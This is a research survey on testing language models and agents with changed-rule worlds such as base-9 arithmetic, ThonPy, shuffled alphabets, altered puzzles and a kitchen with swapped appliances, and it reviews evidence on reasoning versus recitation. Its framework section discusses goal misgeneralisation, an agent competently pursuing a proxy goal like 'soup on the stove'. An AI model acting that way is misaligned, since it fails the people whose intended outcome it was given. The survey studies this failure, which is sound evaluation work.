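# Counterfactual worlds and altered physics as tests of language-model agents

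## What a changed-rule world is and what it is meant to reveal

A changed-rule world, also called a counterfactual world, is a task or environment in which researchers have deliberately replaced one or more of the ordinary rules. For example, addition may be in base 9, heavy objects may fall more slowly than light ones, or a player in a survival game may get diamonds from mining plain stone. Language models learn from text that repeatedly describes the ordinary rules. A model that does well under those rules may have worked the problem out, or it may have seen very similar problems many times before, and researchers can't tell which from its score. They test models under changed rules to help distinguish between these explanations.

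The default world has the ordinary rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a suite of eleven written tasks, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) define it as the set of conditions that underlie most instances of a task in text corpora. Base-10 addition is the default by this definition because it is much more common than base-9 addition. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their models had never seen base-9 addition.

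### Agents, environments and transition rules

Some of these tests only ask for an answer, while others require the model to act as an agent. A language-model agent is a language model that reads observations as text, issues actions, and then reads the results. In *TextWorld*, a toolkit for generating text adventure games, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) already used "agent" in nearly this sense, for a model that reads text and outputs commands such as "take leaflet". Present-day agents also call search engines, run programs and edit files. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in their survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, divide an agent's outputs into plain text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and actions, which fetch information or change something.

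The environment is what the agent acts on. Four parts of it matter here:

- the states S, where a state is the complete situation at one moment, including whatever the agent cannot see;
- the actions A open to the agent;
- the transition rules T, which give, for each state s and action a, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′;
- a reward, or more simply a task condition G, which settles whether the agent has done the job.

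The agent's observations reveal only part of the state, so this setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. For language-model agents, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adds the instruction as a separate element alongside the transition rules and the reward. This separation lets an experimenter change what the actions do without changing the wording of the instruction.

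In these terms, a default world is (S, A, T, G) and a changed-rule world is (S, A, T′, G), where T′ differs from T somewhere that matters for the task. In practice, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) come closest to this definition in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They split a command-line task into an instruction, an environment and a grading script, and change only the environment. In one example, an agent usually saves a file in a certain directory, and the changed environment makes that directory read-only. This counts as a changed rule because an action that used to work no longer does, though one could also call it a change of state, since the distinction depends partly on how the world is described. The survival game with the diamonds is *Mars*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), who altered the terrain, creatures and recipes of an existing game and kept its list of achievements.

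Written tasks fit the definition only loosely, since an answer has no next state. Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the world in which to evaluate it, and they change w. A new rule in a written task changes which answer is correct, whereas in an environment it changes which actions lead to the intended outcome. The intended outcome is the one the task-giver wants, and it stays the same under the new rule.

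For that to hold, the task condition must concern only the outcome. Zhang and colleagues give a general formula that rewards completing the task and may also reward progress at single steps. If a designer rewarded steps along the usual route and kept those rewards after changing the rules, the agent would be rewarded for going the wrong way.

The goal must also be reachable in the new world, and the old route to it must fail. Tang and colleagues search the tree of prerequisites in each new world to confirm that every achievement can be reached. This rules out circular requirements, such as a wooden pickaxe made from wood that only a wooden pickaxe can cut. Singh and colleagues keep a changed task only if an adapted solution passes the grader and the original solution does not. If the goal were unreachable, we could learn very little from an agent's failure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye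 of the Beholder* (2025) points out that a mouse pursuing cheese it cannot get looks just like a mouse wandering at random.

### Why build them

The older motive in this literature is to separate reasoning from recall. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9, but the procedure is the same in both: add the units, carry, and add the next column. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well in either base, while one that has learned a base-10 procedure should do worse in base 9. A model that answers 62 when the prompt specifies base 9 shows reversion, which means it follows the default rule instead of the changed one. A drop in score indicates a lack of general skill only if the changed version is about as hard as the original and the model has understood the new rule. To test that understanding, Wu and colleagues use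 a comprehension check, a much easier question that has different answers in the two worlds. For base 9, they ask which number comes after a given one.

The other motive is to tell whether an agent is pursuing an outcome or merely going through the motions. In the default world, some object, action or route (the usual means) usually brings about the outcome reliably, and as long as it works, both kinds of agent do the same things. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this point to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently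 had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it does count as an agent.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the same idea into conditions. They say a system has functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. For them, the capacity to act toward an objective separates goal-directed from habitual behaviour. They treat all this as a matter of degree, with language models somewhere in the middle, because a model's parameters stay fixed while it works but it can adjust to what it reads in its context. That ability matters because Kenton and colleagues say that most policies trained by reinforcement learning (training through reward) would not count as agents once training has ended and the policy is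 frozen. A language-model agent's parameters may be frozen too, but it can still adjust if it reads in its context that, for example, the heater now cools.

The agent needs some way to learn of the new rule. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent learns of before it settles its policy from changes that come afterwards, without its awareness. Even an ideal agent cannot adapt to the second kind, so if nothing the agent reads or sees could reveal the new rule, its failure to adapt is not evidence about its goal.

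### Hot soup

A pot of cold soup stands in a kitchen with a stove and a refrigerator. The task is "make the soup hot", and the agent passes if the soup is hot at the end. Existing text environments set similar chores. ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, has a family of tasks in which the agent must heat an object and put it somewhere. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) lists the steps for these tasks, which include using the microwave. For the same kind of task, *StateAct* (2024) gives its agent a worked example of putting a hot apple in the fridge, and that plan also uses the microwave.

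Now suppose we swap two transition rules, so that the stove cools whatever stands on it and the refrigerator heats whatever is inside. The soup, the appliances, the available actions and the task condition all stay the same. An agent puts the pot on the stove, waits, and declares the job done, but the soup is cold. Why did the agent do that?

The agent may not have known the rule. The prompt may not have mentioned the swap, or the model may have misread the sentence or taken it for a typo. Its choice would then have been sensible for the kitchen it assumed it was in. This is a capability failure, meaning that the agent missed the outcome because it lacked knowledge or skill, whatever its goal.

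An agent that fails in a changed-rule world may know the rule but act from habit. For example, it might correctly say which appliance heats, yet use the stove, which no longer heats, when asked to heat soup. *Code over Words* (2026) calls this sort of pull semantic inertia. It attributes the problem to policies that go directly from the state to an action and so fall back on the model's priors, meaning what the model expected before it had any evidence from the current world. Its remedy is to have the model first write the current rules as a small program, which a conventional planner then uses to search for actions.

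Or perhaps the agent's goal all along was to put soup on the stove. In an ordinary kitchen, putting soup on the stove heats it, so training that rewarded one also rewarded the other and would not have distinguished between the two goals. An agent with this goal achieved it when it put the soup on the stove. If it was also capable of heating the soup in the refrigerator, this is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained toward.

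All three accounts predict the same action. Write N for not knowing, H for habit and M for the misplaced goal, and suppose that each would make the agent use the stove almost every time:

P(stove | N) ≈ P(stove | H) ≈ P(stove | M) ≈ 1.

By Bayes' rule the observation then leaves the odds between the three where they stood. Running the same trial a hundred times does not help either, if each trial ends at the stove and the agent carries nothing over to the next. What helps is a different observation, one on which the accounts disagree:

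| What the experimenter tries | Does not know the rule | Acts from habit | Pursues "soup on the stove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two appliances | Uses the stove | Uses the stove | Uses the stove |
| Asks which appliance heats | "The stove" | "The refrigerator" | "The refrigerator", if it knows the rule |
| Lets the agent watch the soup get colder and carry on | Switches once it has worked out the rule | Switches, and may slip back later | Leaves the pot on the stove |
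| Blocks the stove and adds a microwave that still heats | Uses the microwave | Probably uses the microwave | Clears the stove |

Each of these predictions assumes a single cause, but a real agent's behavior may well have several. The predictions in the habit column are the least certain, because clearing the stove could itself be part of a familiar cooking routine. In that case, the last test would not distinguish habit from the misplaced goal. A correct answer to the comprehension question can be evidence against ignorance, but an agent that gives one and then uses the stove could still be acting from habit or pursuing the wrong goal.

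Success is easier to interpret than failure. If an agent reads about the swap, puts the pot in the refrigerator and checks that the soup is hot, its behaviour is evidence against all three accounts, unless it succeeded by luck. This does not prove that hot soup is the agent's only goal, because many goals are consistent with any finite record of behaviour.

### Choices in the design

The studies differ in four main ways, and the differences decide which of the accounts above a result can exclude.

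Designers can state the new rule or hide it. Wu and colleagues state it in the prompt, which prevents most failures caused by not knowing the rule, and they use a comprehension check to detect the rest. When the rule is hidden, the agent must discover it through observation or experiment before applying it. Tang and colleagues stress this difference when they compare *Mars* with earlier written tests that contradicted common sense, which mostly measured whether a model could apply a given rule, not whether it could work one out.

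Researchers can also choose whether to tell the model that something has changed, separately from whether they state the rule. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models explore simulated rooms with altered physics and gave them no research task or hint. The best of twelve models, GPT-6-Astra, identified the altered law with adequate experimental support in 16.7% of runs. That rose to 28.6% when the researchers asked it to discover laws, warned it that the laws might be altered, and gave it a clue about the scene. Because they provided all three aids together, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the warning. Singh and colleagues disclosed the exact change, but gave no advice on how to handle it. On the task set where they tried this, disclosure recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance across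 their seven models. This suggests that much, but not all, of the failure in the undisclosed version came from not having the relevant fact.

Tests also differ in whether the model answers a question or acts. In the formalism of Zhang and colleagues, answering a prompt is a single-step decision problem that ends when the model responds. An acting agent sees the result of its action, such as the soup cooling, and gets another turn. It can then recover from a wrong first guess. If it instead ignores what it has just seen, we learn something that a wrong written answer would not show.

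Finally, an agent's goal may come from the prompt or from training. "Make the soup hot" is an instructed goal. A trained goal is one that the agent's behaviour has come to serve through reward during training, and it need not be written down anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents with trained goals, and distinguishes those that competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting from those that no longer do anything sensible.

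Most combinations of these choices have little to do with goals. When the prompt states the rule and asks for an answer, the test measures reasoning, because the correct answer changes with the rule and the model has no further outcome to keep pursuing or abandon. Experiments that ask the agent to find a hidden law measure inquiry, as does free exploration of the kind Yang and colleagues set up, where the agent has no assigned outcome.

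A changed-rule test can provide evidence about an agent's goals only if the agent can act, the outcome stays fixed while the usual means of reaching it stops working, and the agent can learn that it has stopped working. If the goal was given as an instruction, the test shows whether the agent still pursues it when the familiar method fails. Failures in this case will often be due to missing knowledge or to habit, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. It is easier to argue that the agent has a misplaced goal when the experimenter knows the training history and can show that rewards in training never distinguished the outcome from the usual means. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the agent have the capabilities to achieve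 the intended goal in the new setting. In the kitchen example, the experimenter would have to show that the agent can heat soup in a refrigerator. The goal must also still make sense in the new world, as "hot soup" does here. If an agent's new model of the world no longer contains the things its goal refers to, the agent faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis.

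## Written tasks that state the changed rule

The simplest way to change a rule is to state the new one in a question. In 2023, Wu and colleagues did this for eleven tasks with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM-2. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the scores below don't describe current ones. The objections to the study's design still apply to any later test of the same kind.

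Each prompt described the task, the world and one input. The prompts were zero-shot, so they contained no solved examples. The researchers tested nearly every task with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. They compared accuracy in the default and changed worlds. This comparison is fair only if the task is about equally hard in both worlds, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is.

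### Addition in five bases

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the units add up to nine, which is written as 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so the answer is 100. As a check, 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9², which base 9 writes as 100. A model that reverts to base 10 answers 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit above 8.

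The same sum would be useless as a test in base 11 or 16, because neither column reaches the base and the answer is still 89. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 two-digit sums for each base. For bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that always added as if in base 10 would score zero in those bases. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Base | GPT-4, no added sentence | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-3.5, step by step | Claude, step by step | PaLM-2, step by step |
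|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 17.7 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how common each base is in text.

When the prompt included 16 worked examples with the carrying spelled out, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Accuracy reached 99.9% in base 8, 86.9% in base 11 and 88.7% in base 16. The gains had begun to level off by 16 examples, so the researchers doubted that more would close the remaining gap.

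### The other ten tasks

The next table lists GPT-4's accuracy on the remaining tasks. The researchers used step-by-step prompting for every task except program writing. A range means that the task had several changed worlds.

| Task | Default world | Changed world | Default (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what a program prints | Python, positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
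| Write a program | As above | As above | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Give coordinates of objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Write code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
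| Finger a guitar chord | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Name the nth note of a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal set-up | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Numbers all alike or all different | Exactly two numbers alike | 100.0 | 61.0 |

The programming tasks use an invented language called ThonPy, which is Python except that lists, tuples and strings count from 1. The item at position 4 of "qrstu" is therefore "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. The programs are short ones from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and only cases where the two languages give different results count. GPT-4 answered 90.9% of simple questions like the "qrstu" one correctly in ThonPy, but it correctly predicted the output of whole programs only 24.8% of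 the time. GPT-3.5 answered only 25.9% of the simple questions correctly, so it probably scored 10.6% on whole programs because it hadn't understood the new rule.

For the logic task, one of the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 problems by hand. Their made-up illustration says that corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants, then asks whether it follows that corgis are plants, which it does. The prompt told the model not to use common sense. GPT-4 scored 16 points lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals. The researchers had picked problems whose original premises GPT-4 believed and whose correct answer matched its belief about the conclusion. A model could have answered those originals from general knowledge without using logic, so the drop partly reflects how much that knowledge helped. The score on the rewritten problems may also be too high. Wu and colleagues note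 that where a rewrite merely replaced "dogs" with "headphones", a model could swap the word back and solve a problem it remembered.

Half of the 400 four-move chess openings were legal only from the normal set-up and half only from the altered one. GPT-4 judged 87.8% of the openings correctly under the ordinary rules but only 53.6% with the altered set-up, even though it named the starting squares of the moved pieces perfectly. If it had kept applying the ordinary rules, it would have got most answers backwards and scored about 12%. Its score near 50% looks more like guessing, so GPT-4 apparently lost most of its skill at this task when the starting position changed, rather than reverting to the ordinary rules.

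In the room task, however, the scores do point to reversion. With the compass rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, while random placement would succeed in about 17%. A score below chance suggests a systematic error, and reversion would cause one, because every object placed by the usual directions would be wrong.

### How much a comprehension check can show

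The arithmetic check asks for the next number, but only half of its 200 questions test whether a model is using the stated base. In those questions the answer depends on the base. For example, the number after 18 is 19 in base 10 and 20 in base 9. The other half use numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20 is 21 in both bases. A model that ignored the base would therefore get 50%. In base 9, Claude got 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, so there is no sign that either understood the rule. GPT-4's 90% is much better evidence of understanding, since it must have correctly answered at least 80 of the 100 questions that depend on the base.

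Some of the checks were weak in other ways. In the room task, the model could pass by copying, because the prompt had already given the new compass directions it had to write out. The ThonPy check required the model to run a little code, and Wu and colleagues concede that a model could fail it while understanding the rule. They claim only that the checks test "surface understanding". A model that passes has probably read the rule but may still lose track of it over several steps of work.

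### Correlated scores and step-by-step prompting

Scores under the default and changed rules tended to rise and fall together. When Wu and colleagues lengthened the numbers in addition problems from two digits to three and then four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 87.1% and then 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 32.2% and then 14.6% in base 9. When GPT-4 had to find two and then three missing cards in the game SET instead of one, its accuracy fell from 100% to 24% and then 15% under the real rules, and from 61% to 6% and then 3% under the changed ones. On most tasks, the models that did better under the default rules also did better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist, and that ordinary benchmarks remain a useful guide to performance elsewhere.

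We would expect this correlation if a model used partly the same procedure in both worlds. However, two separate procedures would also produce it if both were worse at longer problems, so it is only weak evidence of a shared skill. One exception was PaLM-2, which was less accurate than GPT-4 in the ordinary room task (84% against 98%) but scored 91% with the compass rotated by 180 degrees. Perhaps it had trained on more text that used such coordinates. Another possible explanation, which the researchers take from earlier work by others, is that larger models rely more on their training text when a task contradicts it.

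Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped. It raised GPT-4's score on altered SET from 21% to 61% and on transposed melodies from 20.4% to 44.9%. But in base 8, GPT-4's score dropped from 82.3% to 60.2%, and PaLM-2 got worse even in base 10. The researchers suggest that the request may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one. Or the model may have memorised the answers without the method, so it makes mistakes when it has to write the method out.

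Reasoning at length did not reliably narrow the gap between scores in the default and altered worlds. In chess, it added 14 points under the normal set-up and fewer than 4 under the altered one. In the room task, it raised the default score from 79% to 98% but lowered the score for shuffled directions from 34% to 13%.

### Later models

A limited search found no full rerun of the eleven tasks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed for them. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses similar arithmetic data, which pair base-10 sums with sums in other bases, including the same four alternative bases.

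*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning. On problems with rules that contradict known facts, their accuracy was 41.2% and 36.0%, versus 74.8% and 64.2% on a comparison set. The paper attributes the gap to recitation, based partly on the models' written reasoning. Reinforcement learning did not remove the gap in these two models, but much larger models may behave differently.

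### Is the changed version just harder?

Wu and colleagues raise the objection that the changed version may be harder for anyone. Base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A musician might play a tune in a new key by recalling it in the usual key and then shifting each note, which adds a step.

The sampling also made the two versions of the task differ in more than the rule. Every base-9 sum in the test involved carrying, because without a carry the answer is the same in both bases. The base-10 sums were not filtered this way, and about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need no carrying. This can't explain much of the gap, since GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on the base-10 sums, most of which did need a carry.

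The most detailed debate over this objection concerns letter-string analogies. A solver sees "a b c d" turn into "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 did better on such problems than 57 undergraduates.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting training data. They shuffled the alphabet and, in some problems, used a larger step between letters. One shuffled alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t n", so if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n". A model that reverts to the usual alphabet would answer "b f z u". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these problems. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reported a similar decline.

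Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled version also tests whether the solver can work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting items in a list. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and it solved the problems about as well as human participants. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than the participants. They concluded that the models could draw the analogies but had been failing at the counting.

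This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve shuffled problems that it had probably never seen, but weaker evidence that counting was the only difficulty. Plain GPT-4 was told to answer without explanation, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning. A third set-up, with free reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code. The version with code was also tested on only 120 problems, which the researchers scored by hand.

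Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 263 people and used more alphabets, including some made of symbols. They also borrowed the comprehension check, asking the models for the letter before or after a given one, and the models generally answered correctly. This result makes the counting explanation less convincing for the easiest problems, which mostly require moving one letter along the printed list, but a solver who has to look up several letters in a row has more chances to make a mistake.

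On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. Human scores stayed roughly level across alphabets, while the GPT models' scores fell. If the new alphabets had made the problems much harder in themselves, people's scores should have fallen too. On the most complex problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so we can learn little from those results about the effect of familiarity.

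Another test in the same study involves no letters or counting. The solver fills a gap in a grid of digits that follows a pattern. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score (79.2%), so unfamiliar symbols alone don't always cause trouble. Moving the gap may matter because a model trained to predict the next word can fill a final gap by continuing the text, but can't do so when the gap is elsewhere. If so, the move made the task harder only for the model. Lewis and Mitchell did not try step-by-step prompting or test models trained to reason.

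*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) similarly found that children and adults easily transferred their knowledge to unfamiliar domains, but the models did not.

The human results are evidence against the view that the changed tasks are simply harder for everyone, at least for the easier analogies. They don't show that the models were reciting answers, because a model that does better on familiar tasks may have stored the answers, or it may have a real method that works more reliably where it has had more practice. For example, without the step-by-step sentence, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The two bases need nearly the same work, so intrinsic difficulty can hardly explain the gap, but either stored answers or extra practice could.

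Base-10 accuracy declines more slowly than accuracy in other bases as sums get longer, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation. But practice with a method would also slow the decline, because it reduces errors in each column. Practice seems to explain much of the difference, since 16 worked examples were enough to raise GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%.

### What a difficulty-matched control would look like

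The sums themselves would have to match. In base 9, 27 + 62 takes two carries and gives 100, because each column, including any carry, adds up to exactly the base. The same is true of 38 + 62 in base 10. A test made of such pairs would equalise the carrying and the length of the answers. This is harder to do for ThonPy, because its new rule has exceptions for dictionaries and negative positions, which work as they do in Python.

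The prompts for the ordinary and changed versions should also match. Lewis and Mitchell printed the alphabet even when it was the ordinary one, so that both versions had the same extra line. The ThonPy prompt contained a long explanation and a list of examples that the Python prompt lacked.

To test whether side tasks such as counting cause the gap in scores between the two worlds, an experimenter could print a number under each letter of the alphabet, or supply a table of single-digit sums for the base in use, in both worlds. If the gap then disappeared, the model's trouble was with looking things up, but if it remained, the trouble would more likely lie in applying the rule. Giving the model code works less well, at least for arithmetic, because a program can do the whole sum and leave the model little to work out.

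Even if the sums were perfectly matched, the model would have had far more practice in base 10. Researchers could test whether base 9 is harder to learn by training a small model from scratch on equal amounts of both. If it did equally well in each, the gap in ordinary models would be due to their greater exposure to base 10. Distinguishing stored answers from a practised method would still require other evidence, such as measurements of the computation inside a model, which researchers have made for off-by-one addition.

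Finally, the experimenter should record which wrong answers the model gives, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. For 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that adds in base 10 answers 89, and one that works in base 9 but drops the first carry answers 80. Mostly errors like 89 would mean the model was falling back on base 10, while mostly dropped carries would mean it was following the new rule but making slips. In that second case, the errors would be better explained by the task being harder than by the model reciting what it had learned.

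## Familiar puzzles and board games in altered form

Researchers can make an altered puzzle easier than the original so that a model's failure can't be put down to added difficulty. They take a puzzle that models have probably seen many times, edit one condition, and check whether a model solves the new puzzle or the old one. In one well-known puzzle, 100 people pass 100 closed lockers, and the nth person switches every nth door between open and closed. Working out how many doors end up open takes some number theory. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an edited version in which every second door is obviously closed. If a model still goes through the factors of each locker number, the difficulty of the new version doesn't explain why.

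The paper's puzzle writers were also told to check that large models still gave the old solution. The resulting puzzles are useful for studying how models revert to it, but not for estimating how often they do. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) makes similarly small edits to familiar puzzles and adds versions whose wording nudges the model toward the right answer.

### Rabbits that never breed

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the original, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The altered version makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits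 as temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. In another case, the prompt said that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between pegs), but a model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The full set has 80 puzzles, built on ten classic ones, and 84 maths problems. For the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote five variants of each of 220 competition and benchmark problems. A stronger model checked that each variant was consistent and solvable and had a different solution, and a person with mathematical training reviewed those that remained. This left 84 of the 1,100 variants.

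The researchers compared models trained to reason at length with related models that answer more directly. Some pairs are the same model with its thinking mode on and off. They report ordinary accuracy and accuracy among only the answers that show an understanding of the question. To judge understanding, they had GPT-4o-mini check the first 15 paragraphs of each answer for steps like those in the correct solution. The table gives both scores for the puzzles as percentages.

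| Models (direct / reasoning) | All answers, direct | All answers, reasoning | Understood only, direct | Understood only, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 67.7 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off / on | 64.5 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 73.3 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 65.9 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
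| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 40.9 | 39.1 |

The two Qwen3 models scored much lower with thinking, although they showed understanding more often (for the smaller model, in 96% of answers with thinking and 84% without). Gemini's score barely dropped. For DeepSeek, most of the gap in the last two columns disappears when all answers are counted. Ordinary accuracy is the safer measure, because the other score compares a different set of answers for each model, and an early paragraph that resembles the correct solution already suggests that the model will reach it.

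The maths half also has some wrong official answers. One sample problem asks for every real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are distinct integers from 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The official answer is 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 1/84. The paper prints only six sample maths problems, and two have errors, so there are probably more among the 84, and a model that solves those problems correctly may be marked wrong.

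### Why more reasoning can bring the old answer back

Jang and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning belonged to the old problem. They converted each paragraph rᵢ into a vector that represents its meaning, and did the same for the solutions to the original and modified problems. The contamination ratio is the share of the p paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

S = (1/p) Σᵢ 1[cos(rᵢ, r_orig) > cos(rᵢ, r_mod)].

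Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. When reasoning models got the answer wrong, their later paragraphs tended to be more contaminated than their earlier ones. The direct models showed no consistent pattern.

This could happen because a model writes each sentence based on the text so far. Once it has mentioned Fibonacci growth, the familiar next step becomes more likely, and so does the one after that. A long answer also leaves more room for text that questions a condition the model had first accepted. However, a correlation between length and contamination doesn't show that length causes contamination, since a confused model may write more.

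Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a set number of tokens (word fragments) and made the model answer. These are its percentage accuracies on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| Limit on reasoning | Changed problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 72.8 |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0 | 57.4 |
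| 6,000 tokens | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 |

The model did better on the changed problems when its reasoning was limited. In a fair number of cases, it must therefore have been close to the right answer early on and then abandoned it, although errors in the official answers may account for part of the improvement. The same limits made its results much worse on the original problems, where the familiar method is correct.

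A model has some reason to suspect a typo, since someone who sends in a famous puzzle with one odd word may well have misquoted it. The researchers tried three reminders that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow the instructions. These raised accuracy on the changed AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, so suspicion of typos explains some of the reversion to the original problems, but probably not most of it.

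The effect of longer reasoning also differs between models. On the changed problems from MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 26.5% at low reasoning effort, 37.5% at medium and 38.5% at high. Its scores in the main maths comparison match the low setting, so that comparison understates what it can do. But in *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning often made them worse at following instructions, partly because they neglected simple constraints.

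### Everyday defaults

A default can also mislead a model when nobody has changed a rule. Suppose you have to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and you can walk or drive. A short distance usually favours walking, but here you have to drive because the car has to get there too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) calls this an implicit physical constraint, which is one of the test's 20 categories of five questions each.

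Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on this category. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 0%, which is below chance and again suggests a systematic mistake. The other six must have averaged about 53%. Over all 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and the two GPT-4o models scored 39.7%. Developers have released stronger models since.

Extended thinking raised scores by about three points overall, but its effect varied widely between categories. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 33.3 points on questions about social intent and lowered GPT-5.4's by 26.7 points on naive physics. Each category had only five questions, and Tang had no formal human baseline to confirm that people find them easy.

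These questions resemble the kitchen example because the usual action, walking to a nearby place, doesn't achieve the goal of returning the car. But the model has to identify the relevant condition itself, whereas the rabbit puzzle includes the decisive condition in its text. A wrong answer here may mean that the model never took the car into account.

### Unfamiliar chess under the ordinary rules

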